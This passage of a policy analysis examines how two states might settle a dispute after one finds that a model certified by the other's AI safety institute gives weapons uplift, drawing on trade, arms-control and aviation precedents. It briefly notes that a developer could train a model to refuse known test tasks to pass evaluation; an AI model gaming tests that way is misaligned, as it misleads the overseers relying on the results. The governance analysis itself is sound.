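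Negotiators wrote these rules for sectors with many laboratories, where a manufacturer can take its product to another laboratory if one loses recognition. Developers in State B may have no alternative to the institute. A partial suspension would help, and the agreement's telecoms annex contains a precedent. During a two-year trial period, a party that documented objective reasons could propose limiting the scope of a body's recognition instead of excluding the body. The body could apply for reconsideration once it had corrected the fault. Article 8 has no such option, but Article 22 gives an annex priority over the main text where they conflict. An annex on weapons findings could therefore allow State A to suspend recognition of only the institute's biology work, and could also shorten the timetable.

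### Withdrawal and termination

Suspension lasts until both parties agree on the institute's future, so State A could keep it in place indefinitely. To remove the institute from the list for good, State A would have to use Article 9, which gives State B much more power. State A sends a written proposal, the institute gets at least 30 days to respond, and State B has 60 days to confirm or oppose the proposal. If State B opposes it and supports the institute's competence, the institute stays on the list. The parties may then verify the institute's work jointly. After that, State A can propose withdrawal again, but State B can also oppose it again.

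The difference makes sense, because suspension protects State A while the facts are uncertain, whereas withdrawal is meant to last. However, an institute could stay listed but suspended indefinitely. State A would lose little from this, but State B would have a government institute whose findings its partner ignored, and no date on which anyone had to review the suspension.

State A could also leave altogether. Article 21 allows either party to end the agreement, or a single annex, with six months' written notice and without giving a reason. If a party ends a single annex, both parties must try to agree on an amendment that preserves the others. If they cannot, the entire agreement ends after the same six months. If the rules on AI weapons findings were an annex to a broad trade agreement, State A could not be sure of dropping them without also losing recognition for telecoms equipment and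 medicines. State B could threaten to cause that loss by refusing to agree to an amendment. A separate agreement on AI would avoid this problem, but it would also remove a reason for both governments to act moderately.

### What happens to earlier findings

Suspension under Article 8 applies to results that a body produces afterwards. State A must keep accepting earlier results unless its regulator decides otherwise on health, safety or environmental grounds, or because of a failure to meet another requirement within the scope of the annex. The agreement has the same rule for withdrawal and termination.

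Suspending State B's institute would not cancel any certificate it had already issued, including Model M's. State A keeps Model M off the market through the immediate measures that Article 15 allows. State A's regulator has to make a further decision for every other model the institute has certified.

The default rule suits ordinary goods fairly well but suits AI less well. A laboratory that has become careless this year may have tested a radio properly five years ago, and recalling every radio it ever approved would be wasteful. With AI, a weak elicitation method may have affected every certificate the institute has issued, and a hosted model keeps serving new users as long as its certificate is accepted. State A should therefore review the old certificates when it suspends the institute. The regulator could keep those that a sound method would support, set a deadline for retesting others,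 and immediately set aside any that cover a very capable model tested with a plainly inadequate budget.

State B's institute could certify several more models during the 20 days, even though State A has already contested its competence. State A would have to accept those findings or find a safety reason for rejecting each one, because the duty of acceptance ends only when the suspension begins. The parties could prevent this by agreeing that new findings from a contested institute do not take effect until the committees have finished.

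### Model M, day by day

The timetable below applies the EU–US rules to the invented case. It assumes that the two institutes finish the retest grid in 30 days, which would be fast, and that its results indicate poor testing.

| Day | What happens | What State A still has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | State A restricts Model M and tells State B the same day | All the institute's other findings |
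| 30 | State A contests the institute's competence in writing | The same, and any new findings |
| 40 | The sectoral committee has not agreed, so the matter goes to the joint committee | No change |
| 50 | The joint committee has not decided, and State A requests suspension | Findings from before the suspension, except any its regulator sets aside |
| 60 | State A proposes withdrawal | No change |
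| 90 | The institute's minimum time to respond ends | No change |
| 120 | State B opposes withdrawal, so the institute remains on the list but under suspension | No change |
| About 300 | The agreement ends, if State A gave notice on day 120 | Findings from before the agreement ended, with the same exceptions |

State A could have contested the institute on day 0 and suspended it on day 20. That would have saved a month, but State A would have had evidence only about Model M, not about the institute's competence. If the grid had then shown that the developer changed the model, State A would have suspended a blameless institute and needed State B's agreement to settle its status.

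The other causes lead to different steps after day 30. If the cause was new elicitation, State A would announce a stricter test requirement, which could take effect on day 90, or sooner if safety required it. If the model had changed, State A would ask State B's institute to assess the current version and would leave the institute's other findings alone.

### Article 16 and the electrical safety dispute

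Article 16 allows a party to suspend its obligations under all or part of an annex without waiting for a committee. Besides the case of new tests mentioned earlier, it applies when a party loses market access because the other has not fulfilled its obligations, or when the other party no longer maintains legal and regulatory authorities able to implement the agreement. None of these grounds covers a missed hazard. State A has not lost access to State B's market, and State B's institute still exists and has its legal powers despite its mistake. State A could perhaps rely on Article 16 if State B had closed its institute or removed the power to supervise it.

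State B might have a better claim to use the article. If State A stopped accepting certificates without following Article 8, it would break the agreement and deny State B's developers market access, and State B could suspend its own obligations in return.

The EU used Article 16 against the United States in 2003, in a dispute over electrical safety. The American regulator was the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets rules for workplace equipment. OSHA explains in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2008) that it reviews each laboratory's facilities itself before recognising the laboratory, and audits it on site every year. Under the agreement, OSHA was expected to rely on European authorities to assess laboratories in Europe.

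The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003) concluded that the United States had not followed the agreed procedures for recognising European laboratories, so European products had lost market access. It also concluded that the United States had failed to maintain the necessary legal and regulatory authority, including for OSHA to rely on European on-site assessments. After numerous consultations failed, the EU suspended its obligations under the whole electrical safety annex. The suspension took effect when the EU published the decision on 28 January. The European Commission had to continue talks and report within three years, proposing to lift the suspension if appropriate.

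The suspension seems to have put little pressure on Washington. *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005) explains that no American group was pressing OSHA to make the annex work. American manufacturers did not need an outside laboratory's approval to sell electrical equipment in Europe, so they gained little from European recognition of American laboratories and lost little when it stopped. Laboratories that OSHA already recognised had a fairly protected market and no reason to welcome competitors. OSHA itself was reluctant to rely on foreign certification, and the trade officials who wanted the agreement could not make it cooperate.

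By 2007 the EU was trying another approach, asking OSHA to let manufacturers declare that their own electrical products met the standards, as they could in Europe, without an independent laboratory. OSHA consulted the public in 2008. In December 2010 the trade magazine ISHN reported that OSHA had rejected the request. OSHA estimated that such a system would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the agency lacked explicit legal authority to order recalls or fine companies that made false declarations.

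More than twenty years after the suspension, recognition had apparently not resumed. *Calling on the EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, a policy brief by Guinea, Sharma and colleagues, proposes a new annex for machinery and electrical equipment and treats the sector as outside the working agreement. Industry associations funded the brief, which gives its writers an interest in the proposal, but they have no obvious reason to misdescribe the current situation.

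The annex was already not working before the suspension, so the suspension did not cause this failure. But the case suggests that suspension has little force when the other side gains nothing from recognition. State A would have more influence over State B if State B's developers earned a lot of money in State A. The case also shows how long a dispute can last when a regulator never accepted the arrangement its government signed. State A's own institute may be just as reluctant to rely on foreign testers, and it would supply the evidence against them.

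According to Nicolaidis and Shaffer, the European Commission concluded in 2004 that recognition without aligned standards had proved unattainable, and it favoured agreements between parties with equivalent or common standards. This supports agreeing on test methods for weapons uplift before agreeing to recognise the results.

### Security certificates outside treaty law

Governments recognise one another's security certificates for computer products under the Common Criteria arrangement, which works without binding obligations. It had 36 participants by August 2025 (Common Criteria, *News and Events*, 2025). In the version adopted in May 2000, the participants accept that the arrangement is not legally binding and promise not to enforce it in any court (Common Criteria, 2000).

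A participant may refuse a certificate if recognising it would conflict with national, international or European law. It may also refuse one for a product that will protect classified information, but only for that application. State A could limit its refusal by application in the same way, continuing to recognise Model M's certificate for customer service but not for use in biology laboratories. That would help if the danger came from a specialised version of the model that only laboratories could use. It would be almost useless for an ordinary chatbot, because somebody planning an attack would not need to use it in a laboratory.

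When participants disagree, they negotiate and then take the matter to a management committee, which documents its findings. If that fails, each participant may stop recognising the affected certificates and notify the committee. The arrangement sets no time limit, and its articles do not require the participant to prove that a laboratory was incompetent. State A could therefore stop recognising one certificate without condemning the whole institute, but another state could also stop recognising one of State A's certificates for a poor reason.

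The participants put more effort into deciding whom to trust initially. A new certification body needs the unanimous consent of the existing participants and must complete a shadow certification, in which those participants follow its work on a real product. Afterwards, a voluntary assessment should take place at least every five years. That interval would be too long for AI testing, as would a five-year certificate.

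Under the main articles, participants cannot expel another country's certification body. The participant that represents the body can end the body's status by written notice, and any participant can leave in the same way. If State B refused to remove its institute from a similar arrangement, State A could stop recognising the affected certificates.

The arrangement also limits how much of each certificate other participants recognise. Common Criteria has seven assurance levels, which reflect how thoroughly a laboratory has examined a product. The 2000 text covers the lowest four, and the 2014 text generally covers only the lowest two. BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* explains that when an evaluation goes beyond the recognised level, other participants accept the results only up to that level. State A could similarly accept State B's tests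 for less capable models but test the most capable ones itself. This would save less work than accepting all of State B's tests, but a mistake by State B's institute would do less damage.

France and Germany made a separate agreement for quicker evaluations. ANSSI's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Cybersecurity Evaluation Certificates* (2022) covers tests in which a laboratory has a fixed amount of time to try to break a product. The default is 25 person-days, plus 10 if the product relies on cryptography for an essential security function. Each certification report must state how much work the laboratory did.

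Either country may refuse a single certificate if it has evidence that the certification process did not meet the agreed requirements. It may also refuse one if either country requires its own specific method for that product, which is close to suspending a test method. Each country publishes these exceptions in its list of certified products, so buyers can see which certificates the other country has refused. If the two agencies disagree, the matter goes to the managers of the certification bodies, with no committee deadline, and either country can then refuse the affected certificates even if they meet the requirements.

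The agreement was due to last two years, and the parties intended to make it permanent if the cooperation worked. Either side could leave with four weeks' notice. It suits two agencies that know each other well and hold technical meetings twice a year. State A and State B could use its rule on individual certificates even if they preferred a binding treaty, because Article 8 of the EU–US agreement has no option between restricting a product and suspending the entire body.

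### Suspension for breach under the Vienna Convention

If the recognition agreement is a treaty, State A may also consider the general law on broken treaties. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets one party to a two-party treaty end it, or suspend all or part of it, after a "material breach" by the other. A breach is material if it repudiates the treaty in a way the Convention does not permit, or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If the treaty has more than two parties, a state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the state at fault. The United States has never ratified the Convention, but the International Court of Justice regards Article 60 as largely reflecting customary law, which binds states that have not joined. Article 60 does not apply to the Common Criteria arrangement, because it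 is not a treaty.

An honest testing error may not be a breach. The EU–US agreement requires each party to ensure that its assessment bodies are and remain capable, and to monitor them through regular audits or assessments, but it does not require every result to be right. State B could fully meet these duties and its institute could still miss the uplift. State A would have a stronger case for breach if the institute's testing was habitually poor and State B had never audited it, and a much stronger one if State B had hidden a dangerous result.

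State A might respond that its duty to accept certificates was conditional. For sectors with a trial period, Article 3 of the EU–US agreement makes recognition subject to the understanding that the other side's procedures assure conformity "to the satisfaction of the receiving Party". But the same sentence makes the receiving party's own procedures the standard for that assurance. If State A's institute would have used the same method at the time and missed the same uplift, this argument fails. It works better if State A was already using a stronger method, although State B would then ask why State A had not shared it.

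Even with a good case, State A would usually have to move more slowly than under Article 8. The Vienna Convention requires written notice and normally at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. Article 60 also preserves any rules on breach in the treaty itself, so State A would have to explain why it had not used the agreement's own procedures.

A state that wrongly claims a material breach can end up breaking the agreement itself. In 2011 the International Court of Justice decided a case that North Macedonia, as it is now called, had brought against Greece for objecting to its admission to NATO. Greece argued that its neighbour had already broken their 1995 accord. The court found only one breach by North Macedonia, an army unit's use of a disputed symbol, which had ended in 2004, and held that it was not material. It ruled that Greece had broken the accord.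 If State A stopped accepting State B's certificates because it considered a single missed hazard a material breach, a tribunal could likewise find that State A had broken their agreement.

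## Deciding who settles the dispute

State B may accept that Model M is dangerous but object to the suspension of its institute, or it may deny the uplift. The two governments will first argue in the joint committee. Under the EU–US rules, if the committee deadlocks, State A's suspension takes effect once the 10-day periods expire, and nobody has to decide whether it was justified. State B will probably want a third party to decide that.

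### What the two states disagree about

State A and State B may disagree about whether Model M gives uplift, why State B's institute missed it, and whether the suspension was lawful and proportionate. Biologists and model testers can settle whether the model gives uplift by repeating the tests. The retest grid should explain most of why the institute missed it, though somebody still has to judge what a competent assessor would have found at the time. Whether the suspension was lawful depends on the text of the agreement, the steps State A followed, and whether a narrower measure would have protected State A.

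State A can be right about one of these and wrong about another. For example, if the grid points to new elicitation, State A was right to restrict Model M but wrong to contest the institute's competence. A single verdict for or against State A would hide this. It would also encourage State B to deny the uplift, because admitting it would look like accepting the suspension.

### Germany, Italy and the Fiat 500X

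EU countries accept one another's approvals of new car models, so a manufacturer with Italian approval can sell the car in Germany without further tests. After Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had cheated in emissions tests, Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, tested 53 vehicles from several manufacturers. The German transport ministry suspected that three Fiat Chrysler models, the Fiat 500X, Fiat Doblo and Jeep Renegade, illegally switched off their exhaust cleaning. German newspapers reported that the 500X did so after about 22 minutes, slightly longer than the official test.

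Italy rejected the claim, and around the start of September 2016 Germany asked the European Commission to step in. The two governments did not agree that they had a dispute. In a Reuters report published by Hürriyet Daily News as *Germany goes to EU with accusation of Fiat emissions cheating*, a source at the Italian ministry says the KBA had never objected to Italy's own tests, which had cleared the Fiat 500.

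Under Article 30 of the European Union's *Directive 2007/46/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007), a country that found cars differing from the approved type could ask the approving country to check them. The approving country then had up to six months to act. If it disputed the problem, the two countries had to "endeavour to settle" it, and the Commission called the matter "first and foremost a dialogue" between them. The Commission had to hold consultations where necessary, but the article named nobody to decide the dispute if the countries failed to settle it.

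In January 2017 Italy's transport minister, Graziano Delrio, said that a sovereign country "cannot accept orders". The Italian Ministry of Infrastructures and Transport's *Delrio, FCA emissions case* (2017) also records his argument that it was up to Italy's authority to judge FCA's device, just as Germany's had judged Volkswagen's. According to Just Auto's *Germany v Italy over FCA diesel emissions round two*, Italy complained that the Commission did not appear to have run any tests confirming the German claims. An EU official said the Commission had measured the emissions of one rented Fiat 500X.

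ANSA (2017) reported that the mediation ended on 14 March with an agreement on the "need to take measures". Two months later the European Commission took the first step in legal proceedings against Italy. EU law allows a device that weakens emissions control if the engine needs it for protection. In *Car emissions*, the Commission raised concerns that the manufacturer had not sufficiently justified its device on that ground. More measurements alone could not have settled this, because the answer also depended on how much protection the engine needed and how strictly to read the exception.

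Italy ordered a recall. But more than five years after Germany asked for help, the European Commission's *December infringements package* (2021) accused Italy of failing to penalise the use of the devices and gave it two months to respond or risk going to court. Euronews (2021) names the manufacturer as Fiat Chrysler, by then part of Stellantis.

The mediator therefore got the two sides to agree that something had to change within about six months, without deciding whether Italy had been wrong to approve the car. A similar result would be useful for Model M if State A only wanted a repair. It would be less useful to State B's institute, which would still be under suspicion. The Commission could take Italy to court, which may have made Italy more willing to compromise. A mediator between State A and State B would probably have no such power.

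The EU has since let the Commission decide such disputes. Under Article 54 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), a national authority that finds another country's approval unlawful must refuse to recognise it. The approving authority has a month to object. If it does, the Commission consults the member states and the company, then decides whether the refusal is justified. The Commission can also open a case based on its own tests. It must eventually reach a decision, but the article sets no deadline.

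### Cuba's complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body. Its members promise to consult one another when a problem arises, and later conferences gave each of them the right to call a formal meeting. In 1997 Cuba became the first member to use this procedure since the treaty took effect in 1975, according to Zanders and Hart in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*.

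The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022), by the arms-control specialist Jean Pascal Zanders, gives the fullest account of the dispute between Cuba and the United States. On 21 October 1996, a US anti-drug aircraft flew over Cuba with permission. That December, Cuban officials found *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops, in Matanzas province. Cuba alleged that the aircraft had released the insects. The United States replied that the pilot had only made smoke to show his position to a Cuban airliner below.

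Cuba asked for the meeting on 30 June 1997, and it opened in Geneva on 25 August, within the 60-day limit. The request had to go through Russia, Britain and the United States, which administer the treaty as its depositaries. The United States, the country Cuba was accusing, therefore helped to convene the meeting, and a British diplomat, Ian Soutar, chaired it.

Cuba asked for a body to investigate, the United States objected, and the meeting took no action on the request. A Voice of America report kept by FAS quotes Soutar as saying that the flight and the infestation were both clear, but that the meeting had not established a causal link between them. The United Nations' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records that some participants thought the meeting had lacked the time to resolve everything, while others thought that holding it had fulfilled the duty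 to consult.

The participants had another month to comment, and twelve did. On 15 December Soutar reported that "a definitive conclusion" had not been possible, partly because of technical complexity and the passage of time.

Better evidence might have been available. The Trench points out that Cuba does not seem to have challenged the United States to prove that the aircraft's equipment could not spread insects. The United States did not ask for an independent genetic analysis to find out where the insects came from. The diplomats at the meeting could have requested specialist help but did not, so they had to weigh two accounts of an event that was already ten months old.

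Zanders thinks the process managed the conflict well, since both countries let the matter rest. But an inconclusive meeting would help State A and State B much less, because people would still be using Model M and the other models the same institute had certified. The two states do have one advantage over Cuba, since they can repeat the disputed event as long as somebody keeps the weights.

The procedure was less successful the second time, in 2022, when Russia used it to accuse the United States and Ukraine of illegal work in Ukrainian laboratories. The meeting ended without agreement, and Russia then asked the UN Security Council for an investigation. Only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The outcome of an appeal to a political body mostly reflects who a country's allies are, and any of the council's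 five permanent members could veto an investigation of its own institute.

### Scientists in the beef hormone dispute

In 1989 the European Communities banned imports of beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and in January 1996 the United States challenged the ban at the WTO. The panel's report in August 1997 and the appeal ruling in January 1998 (NUS Centre for International Law, 2017) both went against the ban, mainly because the Europeans had no adequate risk assessment. The Europeans kept the ban, and from 1999 the United States and Canada, with the WTO's permission, charged extra tariffs on European goods.

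In 2003 the Europeans revised the ban, cited new studies and said that they now complied. The United States and Canada kept their tariffs, so the Europeans brought a case of their own in November 2004. The panel took until March 2008 to report. The Appellate Body, which heard WTO appeals, issued its ruling, the WTO's *United States* (2008), in October of that year.

WTO panels generally consist of trade specialists, so in a case like this they take advice from scientists. After consulting both sides, the panel chooses the scientists and sends them written questions. Both sides can comment on the answers and question the scientists at a meeting. In the 2008 case, two of the panel's advisers had worked on the international safety evaluations that the EU was disputing. The Appellate Body held that the panel should not have consulted them. According to the EU's account in The Cattle Site's *WTO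 Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat*, the panel had also wrongly made the EU prove that its own directive was lawful.

The same rule would cause trouble in a case about Model M. It should exclude State B's original testers and anyone who worked on State A's report. But few people can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and if several institutes had examined Model M together, the rule might exclude most of those people. The two states would need to agree on a list of specialists in advance and keep some of them out of pre-release testing.

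The Appellate Body also said that a panel should check whether a government's risk assessment rests on respected science and coherent reasoning, and whether these support the measure. The panel should not decide whether the assessment is correct. A minority view among scientists can be enough, so State A could win even if most specialists doubted its result. This protects a cautious government but leaves State B's institute without a finding on who was right.

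After nearly four years, the Appellate Body could not decide whether the revised ban was lawful because the panel's errors had left it without usable findings. *Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute*, from the US trade representative's office, describes a divided result. It had not been established that the Europeans had removed the original breach, but the Appellate Body also overturned a finding that the United States had acted wrongly by keeping its sanctions. The WTO (2008) reports that the Europeans were satisfied with the ruling even though their exports still faced sanctions. The two sides settled in 2009, when the EU agreed to import more hormone-free beef.

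A government that loses before a WTO panel now has another way to avoid the result, which is to appeal to an Appellate Body that cannot hear the case. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* explains that the Trump administration blocked new appointments until the body lost its quorum in December 2019. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* describes a substitute appeal procedure that 26 WTO members, including the EU and China but not the United States, had joined by the end of 2023.

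### Which body suits which question

Some of the comparison below uses rough figures from the three cases. The rest is a judgement about how each body would probably perform in a dispute about Model M.

| Body | Speed | Technical skill | Neutrality | Access to weights and secret evidence | If it cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint committee | Days or weeks | Low, unless it takes advice | None, since the parties are the judges | Whatever each side chooses to share | The agreement's default applies |
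| Mediator above both states | About six months for Fiat | Depends on its staff | Good, if it answers to neither state | Voluntary | The dispute continues or goes to court |
| Court or arbitral panel with experts | Years at the WTO, perhaps months under special rules | Borrowed from its experts | Good, if the experts had no earlier role | It can ask, and may draw conclusions from a refusal | Existing measures usually continue |
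| Joint technical team | Weeks or a few months | High | Fair, with a neutral chair | The best, if the agreement guarantees it | It reports both views and the tests that might settle them |
| Standing scientific body | Slow, unless it has its own testers | High on general questions | Good, if members act independently | Usually none | It describes the disagreement |

A joint technical team is the best choice to determine whether there is uplift and which pattern the retest grid shows. It could have five members, two from each state and a chair from a third. If the states could not agree on a chair within a week, an outsider named in the agreement would choose the chair. Otherwise State B could block the team by rejecting every candidate.

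Arbitrators should decide whether the institute was at fault and whether the suspension was lawful. They should accept the team's findings of fact unless they see a clear error, since repeating the science in front of lawyers made the hormones case so slow. The joint committee would still be useful for agreeing on a remedy, because governments can accept a compromise there without either admitting it was wrong.

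### The AI candidates in late 2026

NAAIMES, the international network of government testers, would be a natural source of team members. According to AISI, the network's members agree that others should be able to repeat an evaluator's work, but have not agreed on what to keep secret. AISI mentions no role for the network in settling disputes. Its members are also governments, so if State A and State B both belonged, the other members would have to judge one of them and then keep working with both. The network could more easily keep a list of qualified testers and suggest a chair.

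A single respected institute could do the testing instead. CEPA argues that London is the best place for an independent appraisal when the next AI scare comes. Britain's institute was the only body outside the United States to get access to Claude Mythos for safety testing, and it published an evaluation within a week, far faster than any tribunal. CEPA also quotes Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, as saying that its partnership with the US government is "very robust" and rests on intelligence ties. The partnership helps the institute get access to American models, but a state in dispute with Washington might not regard the institute as neutral, and Britain could not judge disputes in which it was a party.

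The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a better claim to neutrality. The General Assembly created it in 2025 with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. It summarises existing research for governments, and its mandate covers only non-military AI. It could help both states understand how reliable a test method is, but it could not find out whether Model M passes the test because it has no laboratory and no right to a company's weights.

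Outside evaluators who work inside a developer's offices would have the fastest access, since they might already know the model, its safeguards and its recent updates. They could preserve logs on the day the dispute began. But the developer decides what they see, and probably what they can publish. They may also specialise in risks other than weapons uplift. CEPA notes that METR concentrates on whether models can replicate themselves and Apollo Research on whether they deceive people. Embedded evaluators would make good witnesses about what changed and when, but the judges should be people who do not need the developer's permission to see evidence or publish findings.

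That leaves a joint team assembled for the case, like the one aviation authorities formed to review the certification of the 737 MAX. No such team exists for AI, and it would start slowly unless the agreement already specified its membership, security clearances and access. Governments have done little to prepare for this. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found particularly clear gaps in how countries share information about risks and practise responding to them.

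*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a more ambitious plan, a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes could pause the development of a model that posed unacceptable risks. This would solve the enforcement problem, but the institutes would be both testers and judges, and State B's institute would belong to the network judging the dispute.

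Any tester could miss the uplift, as State B's institute did, so a joint team should begin by repeating State A's method exactly. If the team then failed to get the same result, that would be evidence against the report, and not only a sign that the team lacked skill.

### Testing the claim without spreading it

An arbitrator can decide whether Model M helps somebody make a pathogen without knowing how to make one. The two states can phrase the dispute as a claim that cleared testers can check. For example, State A might claim that the current version of Model M, with its safeguards on and a budget of 50 million tokens, solves at least half of 200 agreed tasks.

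*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, examining how to turn governance goals into concrete claims that another country can check. It discusses verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and notes that these mechanisms vary in maturity. State A and State B need an answer within weeks, so they would probably have to rely on people watching a test.

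The test could take place in secure rooms at the developer's premises, so that the weights never leave. Before it starts, the team records digital fingerprints of the weights and the tasks. State B's scientists can read the tasks only after the developer has frozen the model, because otherwise the developer could train it to refuse those requests. The scientists can then challenge the marking.

The arbitrators can test State B's complaint about the marking without many people reading dangerous answers. Suppose Model M scores 62 per cent, or 124 correct answers out of 200. Its true score would be below 50 per cent only if at least 25 of those 124 answers were wrong. Cleared biologists could check a random 40 of them. If 25 were wrong, the sample would contain about eight errors on average, and the chance of finding two or fewer would be under 1 per cent. So if the biologists find two or fewer,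 the arbitrators can safely reject the complaint after seeing only the number of errors.

The tasks themselves are harder to keep secret, because somebody has to read them to judge whether they matter in practice. Different specialists could each review one stage of the work, so that nobody outside the two institutes sees every stage, but then none of the specialists could easily judge whether the stages add up to serious help.

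Secrecy can also make a hearing unfair. Some British courts let a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, challenge secret evidence on behalf of a person who cannot see it. After reading the evidence, the advocate usually cannot discuss it with that person, who may be the only one able to explain it. State B is in a better position because it can send its own cleared scientists. Its institute will need to know about the bypass anyway to check that the developer has fixed it.

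International courts have long dealt with expert evidence and state secrets. In the Corfu Channel case, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1949, Britain argued that Albania was responsible for mines that had damaged two British warships. The court sent naval officers from neutral countries to the Albanian coast to find out whether lookouts there could have missed the minelaying. The officers reported that the lookouts would have noticed it, and the court found that Albania must have known. Britain also refused to hand over certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court did not hold the refusal against it.

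Fifty years later, the WTO's Appellate Body took a stricter position in a dispute between Brazil and Canada over aircraft subsidies, saying that a panel may draw unfavourable conclusions when a government withholds information. An agreement on AI should adopt that rule for weights, logs and test records, with an exception for details that the team does not need. If State B refused to produce the certified version of Model M, the arbitrators could assume that the model would have scored as State A claims. If State A refused to let the team repeat its tests, the arbitrators could disregard State A's report.

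The published decision should identify the version tested, the result and the remedy. The technique and the stage of weapons work belong in a confidential annex.

### What applies while the dispute continues

The restriction on Model M can stay in place under the safeguard clause. The harder choice is whether State A must keep accepting the institute's other findings until somebody rules on the suspension.

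The main reason for letting the suspension stand is that wrongly recognising a certificate could do far more harm than wrongly suspending it. State A can compensate a developer for lost sales, but it cannot undo a biological attack that a wrongly certified model made possible. State B also controls most of the evidence about the institute, so it could prolong a dispute if recognition continued while it ran. Some writers would go further and make developers prove that their models are safe. Scholefield and colleagues attribute this view to Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, and contrast it with the work of Luca Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous.

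The argument for letting recognition stand is that State A should not be able to punish an institute just because State A's own officials accuse it. If an accusation is enough, any government can block foreign models whenever a domestic company wants protection. Developers will then gain little from a foreign certificate, and State B will gain little from the agreement. A suspension that proves unjustified may also do lasting damage, because other states may copy it and the institute's best staff may leave. Supporters can add that State A can still protect itself by restricting any model that its own tests show to be dangerous.

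That last point offers limited reassurance, because State A would have to find each dangerous model itself, and recognition was supposed to spare it that work. For weapons findings, the suspension should probably stand by default, but only for a limited time. Article 29 of the European Union's old car directive is a precedent for the limit. It let a country refuse cars for up to six months if they posed a serious risk, even if they met every requirement.

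A limit of 120 days might be enough for Model M. After that, the suspension would lapse unless the joint team had found a fault likely to affect the institute's other certificates. As with an emergency order, the count would pause while State B or its developer delayed access, but would continue if State A caused the delay. This would stop either side from winning by waiting, which the side favoured by the default can do when there is no time limit.

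If the team has not agreed on the cause by day 120, recognition should resume for new findings, provided the institute uses the stronger test method from then on. State A could continue to refuse older findings on the most capable models until someone retests them. This would leave the institute's reputation unsettled, but the two states could make its next certificate safer to rely on without waiting for a verdict.

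## What it costs to call a partner's assessment deficient

State A will need State B's help with the next dangerous model, however the dispute ends. Telling State B that its institute missed weapons uplift puts that help at risk, and the damage depends largely on what State A claims and who hears it. A public statement that nobody can trust the institute may harm relations for years, even if it is true.

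### How the costs arise

State A's institute needs unreleased models, old versions and test records for its own work. Many of these belong to State B's developers or government, who mostly share them by choice. If State B's government is offended, it can ask its developers to stop sharing and give a security reason that State A would find hard to disprove.

State B can also retaliate against State A's own certificates. On 29 January 2026 President Trump accused Canada of "wrongfully, illegally" refusing to certify business jets made by the American company Gulfstream. In return, he threatened to decertify all Canadian-made aircraft (Bloomberg Government, *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats*, 2026) and impose a 50 per cent tariff (Fortune, 2026). Canada's transport minister said he did not interfere in certification (Bloomberg Government, *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream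 Dispute After Trump Threat*, 2026). On 23 February his department certified the two remaining models. Its engineers may have been about to finish anyway, but the certificate is worth less because buyers now have some reason to wonder whether the threats influenced the decision.

Institutes may also become less candid with each other, because a tester who admits to a doubtful result takes a risk if the listener can punish the admission. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a similar problem in Europe, where developers hesitate to give the EU's AI Office access to models because it is a regulator. As an invented example, suppose State B's institute privately warns State A about eight doubtful findings a year, but only three a year after a public accusation. The five lost warnings could easily matter more than one bad certificate. The real loss would be hard to measure because State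 A would not know about the warnings it never received.

If both states stop recognizing each other's certificates, each institute also has to retest the other state's models, which takes its few specialists away from testing new models.

Finally, companies that have built products on Model M may look for another supplier. After Japan tightened controls on exports of chip materials to South Korea in 2019, Japanese companies faced delays and lower demand, and some production moved (Calcara and Meyers, *Transatlantic Cooperation on AI and National Security*, 2026). With Model M, State B's developers would bear most of the lost sales. State A's users might also move to a model that no institute has tested, or to one with public weights and no lasting safeguards.

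### Silence and trade protection

State A could avoid most of this harm by restricting Model M and saying nothing about the certificate. But State B's institute might then keep using a weak method, and other states that recognise its certificates would still be using Model M. If an attack followed, State A would have to explain why it had not warned them. A private warning removes much of this danger and does far less harm than a public accusation.

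Pressure from State A's own developers tempts officials to do the opposite and say too much. They can give in while sincerely believing that they are protecting the public. State A can make protectionism a less plausible motive by running the same tests on domestic models, publishing whether they passed, and announcing in advance what would end the suspension. If it will not do these things, State B has good reason to suspect that motive.

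### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in 2017, and aviation authorities elsewhere relied heavily on its work. A MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018. The FAA's *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019) records that the agency issued an emergency directive on 7 November, which gave crews a procedure to follow if the tail controls started moving on their own. The MAX stayed in service, and on 10 March 2019 one operated by Ethiopian Airlines also crashed, bringing the deaths from the two crashes to 346.

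China grounded the aircraft the next day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed on 12 March. That day the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said its review gave no basis for a grounding and that no other authority had supplied data to justify one. On 13 March Canada grounded the aircraft, citing satellite tracking data that suggested a similarity between the two flights. The United States grounded it a few hours later.

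Evidence that the FAA had certified the aircraft badly came later and concerned MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that MCAS could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees without giving the FAA a revised analysis. MCAS also relied on a single sensor and could repeat its command. FAA (2021) lists both among the safety issues the agency had to resolve.

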